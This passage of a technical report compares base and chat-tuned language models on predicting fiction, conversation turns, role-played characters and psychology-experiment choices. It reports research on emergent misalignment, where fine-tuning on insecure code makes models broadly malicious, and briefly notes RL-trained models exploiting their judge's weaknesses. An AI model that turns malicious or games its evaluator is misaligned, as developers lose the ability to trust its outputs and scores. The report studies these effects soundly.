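| OLMo-2-7B | 1.11 → 0.91 | 2.40 → 2.70 | 35% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.07 → 0.98 | 2.32 → 2.40 | 8% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 1.04 → 0.97 | 2.20 → 2.23 | 3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.16 → 0.91 | 2.53 → 2.99 | 58% |
| OLMo-3-32B | 1.09 → 0.88 | 2.33 → 2.60 | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.10 → 1.21 | 2.37 → 2.54 | 19% |
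| Qwen3-4B | 1.19 → 0.89 | 2.59 → 2.89 | 35% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1.06 → 1.10 | 2.23 → 2.25 | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.14 → 0.76 | 2.50 → 2.94 | 55% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.11 → 0.81 | 2.34 → 2.63 | 34% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.99 → 0.74 | 2.26 → 2.61 | 42% |

All 11 estimates go up, and the workshop stories give similar results. For nine of the pairs, the loss on the model's own sentences goes down, as it did for Li and colleagues. Overconfidence could explain much of the increase in these nine.

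Overconfidence can't be the main explanation for why Llama-3.1-8B became worse at predicting the human author's sentences after tuning. Tuning made the model less certain about its own sentences, whereas overconfidence would have made it more certain. The decline in predicting the author's text is modest, about 0.17 nats per token, but it looks like misprediction.

Mistral-Small-24B is the most encouraging case, because chat tuning barely reduced its ability to predict these stories. Its base version predicts them about as well as other base models of similar size, so a weak base model doesn't explain the small gap. The developers may have tuned it more gently, or the base model may already have been trained on some chat data. Either way, a model can become a chat assistant and still predict literary fiction about as well as the base model it came from.

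Tuning tends to raise perplexity less in larger models. In the OLMo-2 family, the increase is 35% at 7B and 3% at 32B. But perplexity still rises 31% in OLMo-3-32B, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. OLMo-3 does worse than OLMo-2 at both 7B and 32B. This is consistent with the concern that heavier post-training changes a model's predictions more, but two generations from one developer are weak evidence of a trend.

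A perfect predictor would have the same average loss on its own sentences as on the author's, because it would write each possible sentence as often as the author would. The base models already have a gap of 1.16 to 1.40 nats between the two on the *New Yorker* stories, so tuning didn't create the gap. The gap is also larger when a model scores its own output, because that output follows the patterns the model predicts. When four chat-tuned models scored their own output, the human sentences had two to four times as much log loss as the generated ones, but when Sui had a separate model do the scoring, the human sentences had only 2% to 16% more.

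Sui's estimates are also approximate because the software returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. When the author's token was not among them, Sui assigned it a log probability 2 nats below that of the 20th. This usually understates the loss on rare words, and it could make the difference between a base model and its tuned version look smaller or larger than it is.

### Whether the gap lasts through a document

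Neither Li and colleagues nor Sui breaks the gap down by position in the document, though that measurement would best separate new starting weights from changed conditionals. It would be easy to make with Sui's method, which scores each sentence with the whole story so far as context.

The length of the stories still allows a rough inference, since Sui included stories of up to 4,096 tokens. Over a story of 2,000 tokens, a rise of 0.46 nats per token, as for OLMo-3-7B, adds up to 920 nats. If a one-off change in the weights given to different authors caused all of that extra loss, tuning would have to make the story's author less likely by a factor of about 10⁴⁰⁰, which would in practice remove that author from the model.

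The gap is also hard to explain by the model repeatedly drifting back to the Assistant. In the Fixed Share scheme described earlier, an extra loss of 0.46 nats per token requires at least a 37% chance of drifting back at every token. A model that drifted so often would have trouble following a story at all. For OLMo-3-7B, changed conditionals are therefore the most likely explanation, provided the estimate is about right. For OLMo-2-32B, a 3% chance would be enough, so this argument does little to rule out drift in that model.

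The inference depends on medians over sentences, and a direct measurement would be much better. But the median makes it unlikely that all the damage is in the opening lines, because half of a story's sentences come in its second half.

### What readers expect

Psycholinguists compare language models with people in another way, using reading times. Readers tend to spend longer on words that are hard to predict, so researchers can test whether readers slow down on the words to which a model gives a low probability. Researchers usually measure a word's unpredictability by its surprisal, which is the model's log loss on that word.

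Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, used two sets of reading times, one from eye tracking and one from people who pressed a key to see each next word. They predicted each reading time from the length and frequency of that word and the words just before it. They then added a model's surprisal and measured how much the prediction improved.

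Their paper also tests plain prediction, comparing the base and chat-tuned versions of three sizes of Llama 2 and two of Falcon. Perplexity was higher after tuning in all ten comparisons. On the eye-tracking texts, it doubled from 76 to 153 for the smallest Llama 2 and rose from 78 to 93 for the larger Falcon. These values are per word, so they are higher than perplexities per token.

Kuribayashi and colleagues gave the models only the current sentence as context. With so little text, a change in the weights on different writers could easily explain the worse predictions. Even the doubling of perplexity for Llama 2, about 0.7 nats per word, adds up to only 14 nats over a 20-word sentence. Tuning could cause that by making the writer about a million times less likely at the start.

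The results on reading times are harder to interpret. With plain surprisal, the fit to reading times improved after tuning in eight of the ten comparisons, but models that predict text better usually fit reading times worse. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found this across 13 models of different sizes. They suspect that large models memorize sequences, such as names, that still slow human readers down. In Kuribayashi and colleagues' data, too, GPT-2 models from 2019 fit reading times better than Llama 2 does.

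A tuned model that has become worse at predicting text should therefore fit reading times better for that reason alone. Kuribayashi and colleagues allowed for this by drawing a line through the base models' results and checking where chat-tuned models fell relative to it at the same perplexity. The tuned models fell below the line in 32 of 34 cases, which covered two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and several measures of uncertainty as well as surprisal. So tuning made these models worse at predicting writers without the usual gain in predicting readers. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023), which tested other models, likewise found no general improvement in the fit to reading times. It also found no significant relation between that fit and the models' loss on next-word prediction.

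I would not give the reading times much weight on the question of simulating writers, since they measure what an audience expects.

### What can distort a comparison

Perplexity looks like an objective number, but small differences in procedure can produce gaps as large as the ones above.

Chat markers are the most obvious problem, since a novel placed in the Assistant's turn will have a high loss even if tuning didn't change the model's predictions outside that turn. Without the markers, a chat-tuned model may still predict a chat at the start of a document. Kuribayashi and colleagues left out the first word of every sentence because tuned models tended to predict openings such as "Sure, here is my answer". They also repeated the experiment with an instruction to predict the next word and got consistent results.

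Many models were also trained with a special start token before each document. Some predict much worse without it, and software doesn't always add it. A researcher who supplies the token to only one model in a pair may find a difference that tuning didn't cause.

Contamination can make tuning look more harmful to prediction than it is. A base model that has memorized a Wikipedia article will predict it extremely well, and tuning may weaken this memory without making the model worse at predicting new articles. But tuning still raised perplexity on the newer news stories and papers in the test by Li and colleagues, which the models had not seen. Contamination is also fairly unlikely for Sui's stories, because the *New Yorker* ones are behind a paywall and the workshop collection came out in 2025, though some models may have seen some of them.

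*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) reports that a short stage of reinforcement learning barely changed the perplexity of some very small models, for example from 16.7 to 16.9. But the paper describes the measure as perplexity on generated continuations in one place and on reference text in another. Only perplexity on reference text would show that the models still predict what people write, so it is unclear whether this result does.

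Loss per token and perplexity can be misleading when models split the same text into different tokens. Suppose two models both have a total loss of 3,000 nats on a document, but one divides it into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,000. Their losses per token are 2.5 and 3.0 nats, and their perplexities are about 12 and 20, although they predict the document equally well. Matched pairs normally share a tokenizer, so this mostly affects comparisons between model families. Dividing the total loss by the number of words, as Kuribayashi and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

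### Frontier models

These measurements are on models whose weights anyone can download, except for a few GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models in the reading-time study. For the strongest commercial models, the available loss figures are from before post-training. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the log-perplexity (average log loss per token) of the company's models since GPT-3.5. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce important new mathematics. These figures are for base models on held-out code from inside the company, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* also notes. They show that the base models from which chat models are made have become much better at prediction, but not how much of that improvement survives post-training.

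Anthropic published its own curve of pretraining losses for the Claude models on December 4. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic pointed out in its reply that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904, even though o1 is far more capable. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning, and pretraining loss doesn't measure its effects, including any harm it did to o1's predictions of human text.

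Even the trend between base models is somewhat uncertain. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for the change.

Neither company's published figures include the loss of a chat-tuned model on the same text. Measuring it should be easy for them, since they have the test data and both versions of each model. A result on code would be useful, but one on forum posts, letters and fiction would be better evidence of whether today's assistants can still predict what other people write.

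## Speaking as a user or playing a character

Conversation tests a model's ability to simulate people more directly than fiction or news does, because the model has to speak as one particular person answering another. Developers also rely on this ability when they train and test assistants on conversations with simulated users, whom they usually create by telling a chat-tuned model to act like a user.

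Base models predict people's turns in a conversation better than chat-tuned models, as long as the conversation resembles their pretraining text. Chat-tuned models are better at playing a character from a written description, but they tend to make villains too mild, and further training on narrow data can make their characters less stable.

### Predicting people's next turns

Kang and colleagues stopped conversations from five collections just before a person's turn. Three of the collections are open-ended: Reddit threads and two sets of chats between people and AI assistants, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. In the other two, MultiWOZ and DialOp, people ask for help with tasks such as finding a restaurant or planning a day out. Kang and colleagues measured each model's log loss on what the person actually wrote. As Sui did with stories, they also had each model write its own version of the turn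 and measured its loss on that to roughly estimate the model's entropy.

The table gives the Reddit results for the six matched pairs with detailed figures, in nats per token converted from the published perplexities. The base model comes before the arrow and the chat-tuned model after it.

| Model | Loss on people's comments | Loss on its own comments | Perplexity on people's comments multiplied by |
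|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.58 → 3.14 | 2.96 → 1.94 | 1.7 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.37 → 2.60 | 2.85 → 2.35 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.69 → 3.61 | 2.88 → 1.05 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.56 → 3.47 | 2.80 → 1.02 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.67 → 4.87 | 3.15 → 1.33 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.59 → 4.45 | 3.05 → 1.19 | 6.5 |

The chat-tuned model was worse at predicting people's turns in all 30 comparisons, which covered every pair and every collection. The increase in perplexity ranged from 4% for Mistral-Small on MultiWOZ to a factor of 15 for Qwen3-8B on DialOp.

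Some of this is the same overconfidence seen on stories. The tuned Qwen2.5-14B has a loss of about 1 nat per token on its own comments and about 3.5 on people's. Llama-3.1-8B is an exception here too. On WildChat, its perplexity rose after tuning both on its own turns (from 8.2 to 9.5) and on people's turns (from 4.3 to 5.3), so it got worse at predicting people without becoming more confident. Mistral-Small lost the least in all five collections, as it did on Sui's *New Yorker* stories. Because these tests are so different, their agreement makes it unlikely that the model's good result is a fluke.

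The Qwen3 figures may overstate the damage. The tuned versions are reasoning models, which can write private reasoning before they answer, and Kang and colleagues removed any such reasoning from the generated turns. If a person's comment came directly after the prompt, where the model would normally begin its reasoning, the first few tokens could raise the average a lot. On a 20-token comment, an extra 20 nats at the start adds 1 nat per token. Only the chat-tuned models received an instruction to speak as the user, which may also explain part of the gap.

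Kang and colleagues also used MAUVE, which scores how similar two collections of text are. One model converts each text into a list of numbers, and a program sorts these lists into clusters. The score is close to 1 if human and generated texts fill the clusters in the same proportions. On Reddit and the two sets of AI chats, the base models with more than ten billion parameters scored 0.95 to 0.97, while their chat-tuned versions scored 0.50 to 0.90. On the two task-oriented collections, the same base models scored only 0.56 to 0.71, so the near-perfect scores apply only to open-ended talk.

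MAUVE compares the replies without the conversations they belong to, so a reply can be typical of people in general and still make no sense in context. In one WildChat example, a person asked whether the assistant was ChatGPT-4 and then asked what version it was. In place of the second question, the base model wrote "How can we make you the me?" The chat-tuned model wrote "What can you do?", which is bland but fits the conversation.

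In another test, Kang and colleagues used a program to label each turn in MultiWOZ as giving information, requesting it, thanking someone and so on. They then measured how far each model's mix of labels was from the human mix, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Tuning moved Llama-3.1-8B further from the human mix, from 0.20 to 0.27, but moved Qwen2.5-14B closer, from 0.18 to 0.12. Over sequences of three turns, the tuned Qwen2.5-14B was still slightly closer than its base model, at 0.321 against 0.325, and the 7B version showed the same pattern. Chat tuning may help with this kind of human behavior because the people in MultiWOZ were working through a written list of goals, which is closer to following instructions than chatting on Reddit is. The tuned Qwen2.5 models still gave people's actual words a much lower probability than their base models did.

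The clearest difference comes from DialOp, where the user has a private list of preferences for a trip. In one conversation, the other person opened with hi and asked how the user was doing. The human user, the base model and the chat-tuned model all answered that they were fine, but the chat-tuned model then immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Chat-tuned models stated 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per turn on average, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. The real difference may be somewhat smaller, because the chat-tuned models copied the wording of the list, which made their preferences easier for the annotating model to detect.

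Base models sometimes wander off topic or lose track of what the person wanted, so Kang and colleagues don't recommend using them alone. In their "tandem" method, a base model writes several candidate turns and a chat-tuned model picks one without editing it. When Mistral-Small's base version wrote the candidates and the tuned Qwen3-14B chose among them, the moves in MultiWOZ were closer to the human pattern than those of any single model. Chat-tuned models are apparently better at recognizing a plausible human turn than at writing one.

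Kang and colleagues say that both base and chat-tuned models struggle to "unknow" facts that the simulated person wouldn't have learned, which makes it hard to simulate a confused student, for example. But they also report that base models reproduce many typical human errors, though usually less often than people make them.

### An apparently opposite result

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) also measured how well models predict WildChat users, and found that the chat-tuned model did much better than the base model. Without a description of what the user wanted, the base version of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 98.29 on the users' turns, and the chat-tuned version had 26.19. Kang and colleagues used chats from the same collection and a slightly newer Llama of the same size, but found a lower perplexity for the base model (4.33) than for the tuned one (5.30).

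The same base model scores 98 in one test and 4 in the other, so its ability can't explain the difference. The results for a smaller model suggest that something was wrong with the input. Larger base models normally predict text better, but the base version of Llama 3.2 1B had a perplexity of 37.68 on the same turns, far better than the 8B model's.

The most likely cause is the format. Chat markers rarely appear in ordinary web text, but Naous and colleagues used them to open the user's turn when training their own user models. If the base models in the comparison were also given these markers, they had to predict a message after symbols they had learned little or nothing about. Kang and colleagues instead used "User:" and "Assistant:", as many transcripts on the web do.

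Naous and colleagues included opening messages, which Kang and colleagues left out, and this probably also helped the chat-tuned models. Before the first message, there is no conversation to learn from. A chat-tuned model can still expect a request to an assistant, but for a base model the text could be the start of any document. Naous and colleagues also tried several role-play instructions for the chat-tuned models and kept the one with the lowest perplexity on other WildChat conversations.

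Context helped the base model much more than the chat-tuned model. On PRISM, another collection of chats with AI assistants, Naous and colleagues added a short summary of the user's goal to the prompt. This cut the 8B base model's perplexity from 89.98 to 40.86 and the chat-tuned model's from 40.25 to 36.29, shrinking the gap between them from 0.80 to 0.12 nats per token. Most of the base model's disadvantage on PRISM therefore came from a lack of information about the kind of text it was reading, which affects the weights the mixture gives to different kinds of text. That disadvantage is weak evidence of how well the model can write as a user once the prompt makes clear that a user is writing.

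### User models from two starting points

Naous and colleagues then made a fairer comparison by training both kinds of model on the same 343,951 WildChat conversations to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. Their main model, UserLM-8b, started from the base version of Llama 3 8B, and another started from the chat-tuned version.

Both versions had now learned the format, and the one trained from the base model was clearly better. Its perplexity on PRISM was 7.42, compared with 27.25 for the one trained from the chat-tuned model, a gap of 1.3 nats per token. A detector of AI-written text rated the base version's messages 80% likely to be human-written on average, compared with 57% for the chat-tuned version's and 90% for real users'. The chat-tuned version was slightly better at sticking to the user's role and goal.

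Naous and colleagues think that chat tuning, which uses a lot of synthetic text, moves a model away from how users write, so it has to change more to become a user model. The user model from the 8B chat-tuned checkpoint did worse than the one from the 1B chat-tuned checkpoint (27.25 against 18.45), although larger models usually do better. The experiment can't show whether longer training or different settings would have closed the gap. But it is strong evidence that the role-play instruction doesn't explain the whole difference between base and chat-tuned models, because neither version needed one to know that it was writing as a user.

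Chat-tuned models that are only instructed to play a user often stop acting like one. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A real user who asked because they didn't know couldn't answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer in 61% of these conversations, while UserLM-8b did so in 6%. The prompted models also rarely ended a conversation when the real user had.

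An assistant's measured performance depends on which model plays the user. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of math and coding tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. This is doubtful for the math tasks, where the success rate fell from 85% to 46%. UserLM-8b's messages included only 76.5% of the necessary information for those tasks, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o's, so some of the problems may have been impossible to solve from the information given. In coding, the success rate fell only from 70% to 63%.

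Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained small assistants by reinforcement learning on conversations with different simulated users, then had 283 participants compare the results. An assistant trained on conversations with Qwen2.5-14B role-playing as a user beat the assistant it started from 51% of the time, no better than chance. An assistant trained on conversations with a version of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58% of the time.

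Both of these simulated users came from a chat-tuned checkpoint, so a chat-tuned network can still be useful for simulating users. But chat tuning seems to make prompting a poor way to elicit that ability. In a separate automated test, Suh and colleagues found that larger fine-tuned simulators produced better assistants, while larger role-playing models did not clearly do so.

A base model without further training isn't a complete solution either. *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) tested models on 23 tasks of simulating human behavior, and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 26.9 out of 100. Further training on a corpus of 21.4 million interactions raised its average to 41.1. Many of the tasks supply a character, a role or a goal, and a base model has had little practice at acting on such descriptions. The paper also reports that models trained by reinforcement learning with another language model as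 the judge learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which is a worry for any role-play test that relies on such judges.

### Scoring a described character

Most role-play tests describe a character to a model, tell it to play them, and have a second language model rate the performance. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), that second model rates every reply from 1 to 5 on its fit with the character's background, its fit with their style, and whether it stays in character. A reply that mentions being a language model loses points on the last of these.

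Chat tuning helps by such measures. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) scored how well the individual sentences of a response fit the assigned persona, from 0 to 1. The base version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.41 and the chat-tuned version 0.65. The base models also produced usable responses less often, because they were worse at following the instructions. So the gap partly reflects how well a model follows instructions rather than how well it can predict a person.

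Tests of this kind can also penalize a model for correct answers. Kang and colleagues point out that a short description fits many different people. If the description says only that someone is a 40-year-old nurse, a model might give the nurse two children in one run and none in another. Both answers are valid because there are 40-year-old nurses of both kinds, but a score for consistency across runs would count the difference as a fault and favor a model that always produces the same nurse.

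The language models used as judges are another weak point. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could identify which character was speaking in dialogues from novels, scripts and video transcripts. The best models were right about 69% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. A judge that can't identify the speaker is unlikely to notice when a line is subtly out of character.

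A judge that sees one reply at a time also can't notice that a model would give nearly the same reply every time. Kang and colleagues discuss a study in which judges had to decide which of two participants was human, and chose a GPT model over a real person 70% of the time. They argue that this is a sign of imperfect imitation, because judges who couldn't tell the two apart would have chosen the model only half the time. A model can be chosen more often than real people by always giving the most typically human answer, since real people sometimes say odd things.

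### Villains and selfish people

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested whether models can play people with bad morals. They chose 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four levels: moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Jean Valjean is one of the paragons, and the cruel young king Joffrey Baratheon is one of the villains. A language model marked every inconsistency with the character's traits and gave it a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

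S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of all the severities, Dₘ is the highest single one, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A character with two lapses of severity 1 and 3 over four turns would get 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.3.

Leading models of 2025 scored an average of 3.21 when playing paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop came between flawed people and egoists, so the difficulty seems to start with ordinary selfishness. Models lost the most points on traits such as "manipulative" and "deceitful", often because they replaced cunning with open aggression.

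The gap of 0.59 between paragons and villains is modest. By the formula, it corresponds to about one extra point of severity per character. Four additional turns would add 0.6, so a difference in how much the characters speak could also explain the gap.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' trouble playing villains, but they tested only chat-tuned models, so their main result can't show that tuning caused it. Villains made up 2.6% of the characters in the full collection. If they are also rare in pretraining text, a base model might play them poorly too.

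In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested what makes a character hard for chat-tuned models to play. They wrote profiles of 211 characters, about half of them immoral, and had five models play them. Scores differed little between famous and newly invented characters, or between profiles written as lists and as narratives. But every model scored lower when playing immoral characters, both in interviews and in longer scenes with several characters. In the longer scenes, changing a character's profile from moral to immoral lowered the score by up to 22 points out of 100.

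The interview test exaggerates the gap. Its score is the average of five ratings, including one for controlling toxicity, so a model may lose points for playing a vile villain convincingly. The gap also appears in the longer scenes, which are scored without a toxicity rating.

Jun and colleagues also compared a model after supervised fine-tuning with a version that had gone through preference training as well. The gap between moral and immoral characters in the longer scenes grew from 4.3 points to 7.6. The overall score for immoral characters rose slightly, from 15.4 to 17.8, because the stories improved. But fidelity to the character fell from 13.4 to 7.0 for immoral characters, while it rose from 15.9 to 16.7 for moral ones. This is the best evidence that preference training makes models worse at playing immoral characters, though it comes from one comparison of two training stages, neither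 of which is the base model.

### Refusal, caution and inability

A model can fail to play a villain because it refuses, because it plays the part but holds back, or because it can no longer predict well what a villain would say. Only the last would be damage to the model's ability to simulate the character.

Outright refusal probably isn't the main problem in these tests. Yi and colleagues told each model that it was an expert actor, partly to prevent refusals from looking like bad acting. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which ran classic psychology experiments on language models, found that giving a model either of two personas made it refuse much less often than giving it none. It also warns that refusals can distort a comparison even when they aren't scored. If a model refuses more often in one condition than in the other, the remaining answers come from different subsets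 of the cases.

There is more evidence that models hold back when they play a character. *ANIMASK* (2026) had models play characters in simulated stories and compared each decision the character made with the one the model made without the character description. It also interviewed the characters during the story to check that the model still knew who it was playing. When the two decisions differed, the model without the description was the more cautious one. Even when the model knew the character well, that caution still limited how far the character would go.

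Jun and colleagues narrowed the gap between moral and immoral characters without further training. Their method changes how the model chooses its words, so that the parts of the profile about the character's morals have more influence. This would not have worked if the models had lost all ability to write like immoral people, so at least these models must retain some of it.

This is better explained by the model avoiding villainous roles than by it losing the ability to simulate villains. But both could be true, and a judge who reads only the model's output can't tell which is. A better test would be to measure log loss on the lines novelists wrote for their villains. If a chat-tuned model did worse on villains' lines than on heroes', and its base model did not, avoidance alone would not explain the result.

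### Persona-model collapse

Further training can also affect characters of every kind. Training a chat model on insecure code can make it broadly malicious, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that when this happens, the Assistant's character changes and the network also gets worse at telling characters apart and keeping each of them stable.

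The experiment compares fine-tuned models with "base" models, which are GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models before the extra fine-tuning. These were already chat-tuned, so they are not base models in this report's sense, and the experiment shows what more training does to a chat-tuned model. The researchers fine-tuned one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code.

They had each version play 100 characters and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. A typical prompt asks the model to be a senior tour guide who specializes in Himalayan flora and to say whether all children need to learn respect for authority. Each character answered each question ten times. From the answers, Costa and Vicente calculated two numbers:

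- Susceptibility, S, measures how much the characters differ from one another. For each question, it takes the standard deviation of the characters' average answers, and S is the mean of these over all questions.
- Robustness, R, measures how consistent each character is. It is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a character's repeated answers to the same question.

A high S doesn't mean that a model distinguishes characters well. If three characters give average answers of 1, 3 and 5, their standard deviation is 1.63. If the answers become 0, 5 and 5, it rises to 2.36, although two characters are now indistinguishable. Something similar happened after training on insecure code, when S rose by 70% on average and the answers moved to the ends of the scale. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were 0 or 5 rose from 19% before this training to 73% after it, compared with 48% after training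 on secure code.

R fell by 75% on average, which means that a character's repeated answers varied about four times as much as before. But it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss of consistency came from fine-tuning of any kind, and the harmful content added a smaller amount. The harmful content also made the changes larger. When a character's answers varied after secure training, they usually differed by one point on the scale, whereas after insecure training they often differed by two or more. In an earlier version of the paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Costa and Vicente reported similar results with a partly different set of models. S rose by 55% and R fell by 65%.

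The loss of consistency after harmless training may be more relevant to ordinary chat tuning than the effect of insecure code. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced the two measures, also suggests that post-training affects consistency. It found that model family explained 96% of the variation in R, while size had no systematic effect. However, companies also differ in their pretraining, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

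R is a narrow measure because Costa and Vicente sampled answers at a temperature of 0.1, which strongly favors the most likely one. At that temperature, a model that assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two ratings would give the first 98% of the time. R therefore detects cases in which two ratings are almost tied but misses most other changes in the underlying probabilities.

Costa and Vicente checked whether fine-tuning had damaged the models' general abilities. Scores on a broad knowledge test didn't fall detectably, and all three versions of GPT-4o got 300 out of 300 on a task that required looking up a number and answering in the same format. But the coherence of Qwen3's free-form answers, scored out of 100, fell from 98.8 to 45.6 after secure training and to 51.2 after insecure training, so its unstable characters may be part of a wider problem. GPT-4o's coherence only fell from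 99.5 to 95.8 after insecure training, which makes it the most convincing case of damage to role-play in particular.

The size of the effect also depends on how intensively the model is trained. With a lower learning rate and three other harmful datasets (on medicine, finance and extreme sports), S rose by only 4–16%. R fell by 38–47%, compared with a 26% drop after training on good medical advice.

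The Assistant played all of these characters on request, so an erratic or malicious Assistant could in principle produce the same answers. Costa and Vicente reply that the original models gave low ratings to questions about care and fairness when they played toxic characters, whereas most of the models trained on insecure code gave high ratings to almost everything, even when they weren't asked to play a character. These high ratings don't look like those of a toxic character that the original models could already play.

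They also measured Qwen3's internal activity as it processed descriptions of 1,000 characters, and calculated how many independent directions the differences between the characters spanned. In the last layer, just before the network predicts the next token, this number was 10.5% lower after insecure training than in the original model. The drop was about 7 percentage points larger than any change from secure training. The network's representation of the characters relative to one another must have changed, because a shift of all characters in the same direction would have left the number unchanged. Across all 94 layers, though, the average difference between the two kinds of training was only about half a percentage point, and each kind was run only once.

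## Predicting what people choose and answer

Experiments and surveys allow a more objective test than role-play because researchers know what each participant chose and don't have to judge whether an imitation is convincing. They can give a model everything the participant saw before a choice and measure the probability it assigns to the participant's answer. When the list of options is short, they can also compare the model with random guessing, which has a loss of 0.69 nats per choice between two options.

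Base models usually do better on these tests when the prompt includes the person's earlier choices, but chat-tuned models often do better on single questions, especially ones that most people answer the same way.

### Choices in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a set of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and every response in order.

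In one experiment, participants decide whether compound words exist in English. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but also rejected the real word "seaplane". A good model of this person should give that mistake a reasonable probability, whereas a good assistant would answer correctly.

Binz and colleagues tested Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models on participants they had set aside for testing, and computed log loss only on the participants' responses. They left out chat markers because all the models, including the chat-tuned ones, did better without them.

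Every kind of post-training made the predictions worse on average. The effect size (d) was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training to reason step by step and 0.07 for training to process images. The base model predicted better in almost every direct comparison. The best model overall was Qwen2.5-72B, partly because newer Qwen generations have no base model of that size.

The gap between base and instruction-tuned models has also grown, from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people. The newer chat-tuned models may have improved too, but by less than their base models did. The trend fits the worry that heavier post-training changes the predictor more, as the two OLMo generations suggested for fiction, but it again comes from a single developer.

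The loss of fit appeared in every type of experiment. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports an average d of 0.18 for language experiments, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn the shortcuts and biases in human reasoning, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

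### How large these effects are

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the individual values vary. Binz and colleagues calculated d for each experiment from the losses of the base model and its post-trained version, then averaged the results across experiments. In an invented example, if tuning raises the average loss by 0.055 nats per response and the losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, d is 0.11.

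Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so all of these effects are below the threshold for small. If the losses followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen loss from the tuned model is higher than one from the base model 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

This may understate the importance of the difference. Some choices are easy to predict and others are nearly random, so losses vary a lot, and that variation lowers d even though both models are tested on the same choices. In the invented example, perplexity rises by 5.7%. The average participant in Psych-201 gave about 125 responses, so that person's whole set of responses would be nearly 1,000 times less probable under the tuned model than under the base model.

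A factor of 1,000 is still small enough that a one-off change in the starting weights could explain it. The gap at the end of a session would help show whether the model's initial expectations fade, but Binz and colleagues report only averages over whole sessions.

### Whether the models are only overconfident

Binz and colleagues argue that overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because it wouldn't change a model's accuracy (how often its most likely answer matches the participant's). But accuracy was lower after post-training on the experiments with a fixed set of options, so tuning must have changed how the model ranked some answers, as it did in the word-guessing test on LAMBADA.

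The argument shows that overconfidence can't be the only cause of the extra loss, but it could still cause most of it. Many choices in these experiments are close to even, so a tiny shift in the model's prediction can change which answer it ranks first. Suppose people choose a gamble 52% of the time, and tuning moves the model's prediction from 52% to 48%. Accuracy drops by four percentage points, but the loss rises by only 0.003 nats. If the model then becomes overconfident and gives the gamble 10%, the loss rises by more than another 0.5 nats.

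A direct test would find the best temperature for each tuned model and measure how much of the gap remains. The accuracy result shows that tuning changed some predictions in ways no temperature can fix, but without that test, it is unclear how much those changes matter.

### Describing the participant

Researchers often tell a model whom to simulate. To test whether this helps, Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, in which the participant stated facts such as age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The interviews barely changed the fit (d between −0.02 and 0.02). The effect was about equally small for base and chat-tuned models, so chat tuning can't explain why the interviews didn't help. They didn't help in developmental experiments either, where age is known to affect behavior.

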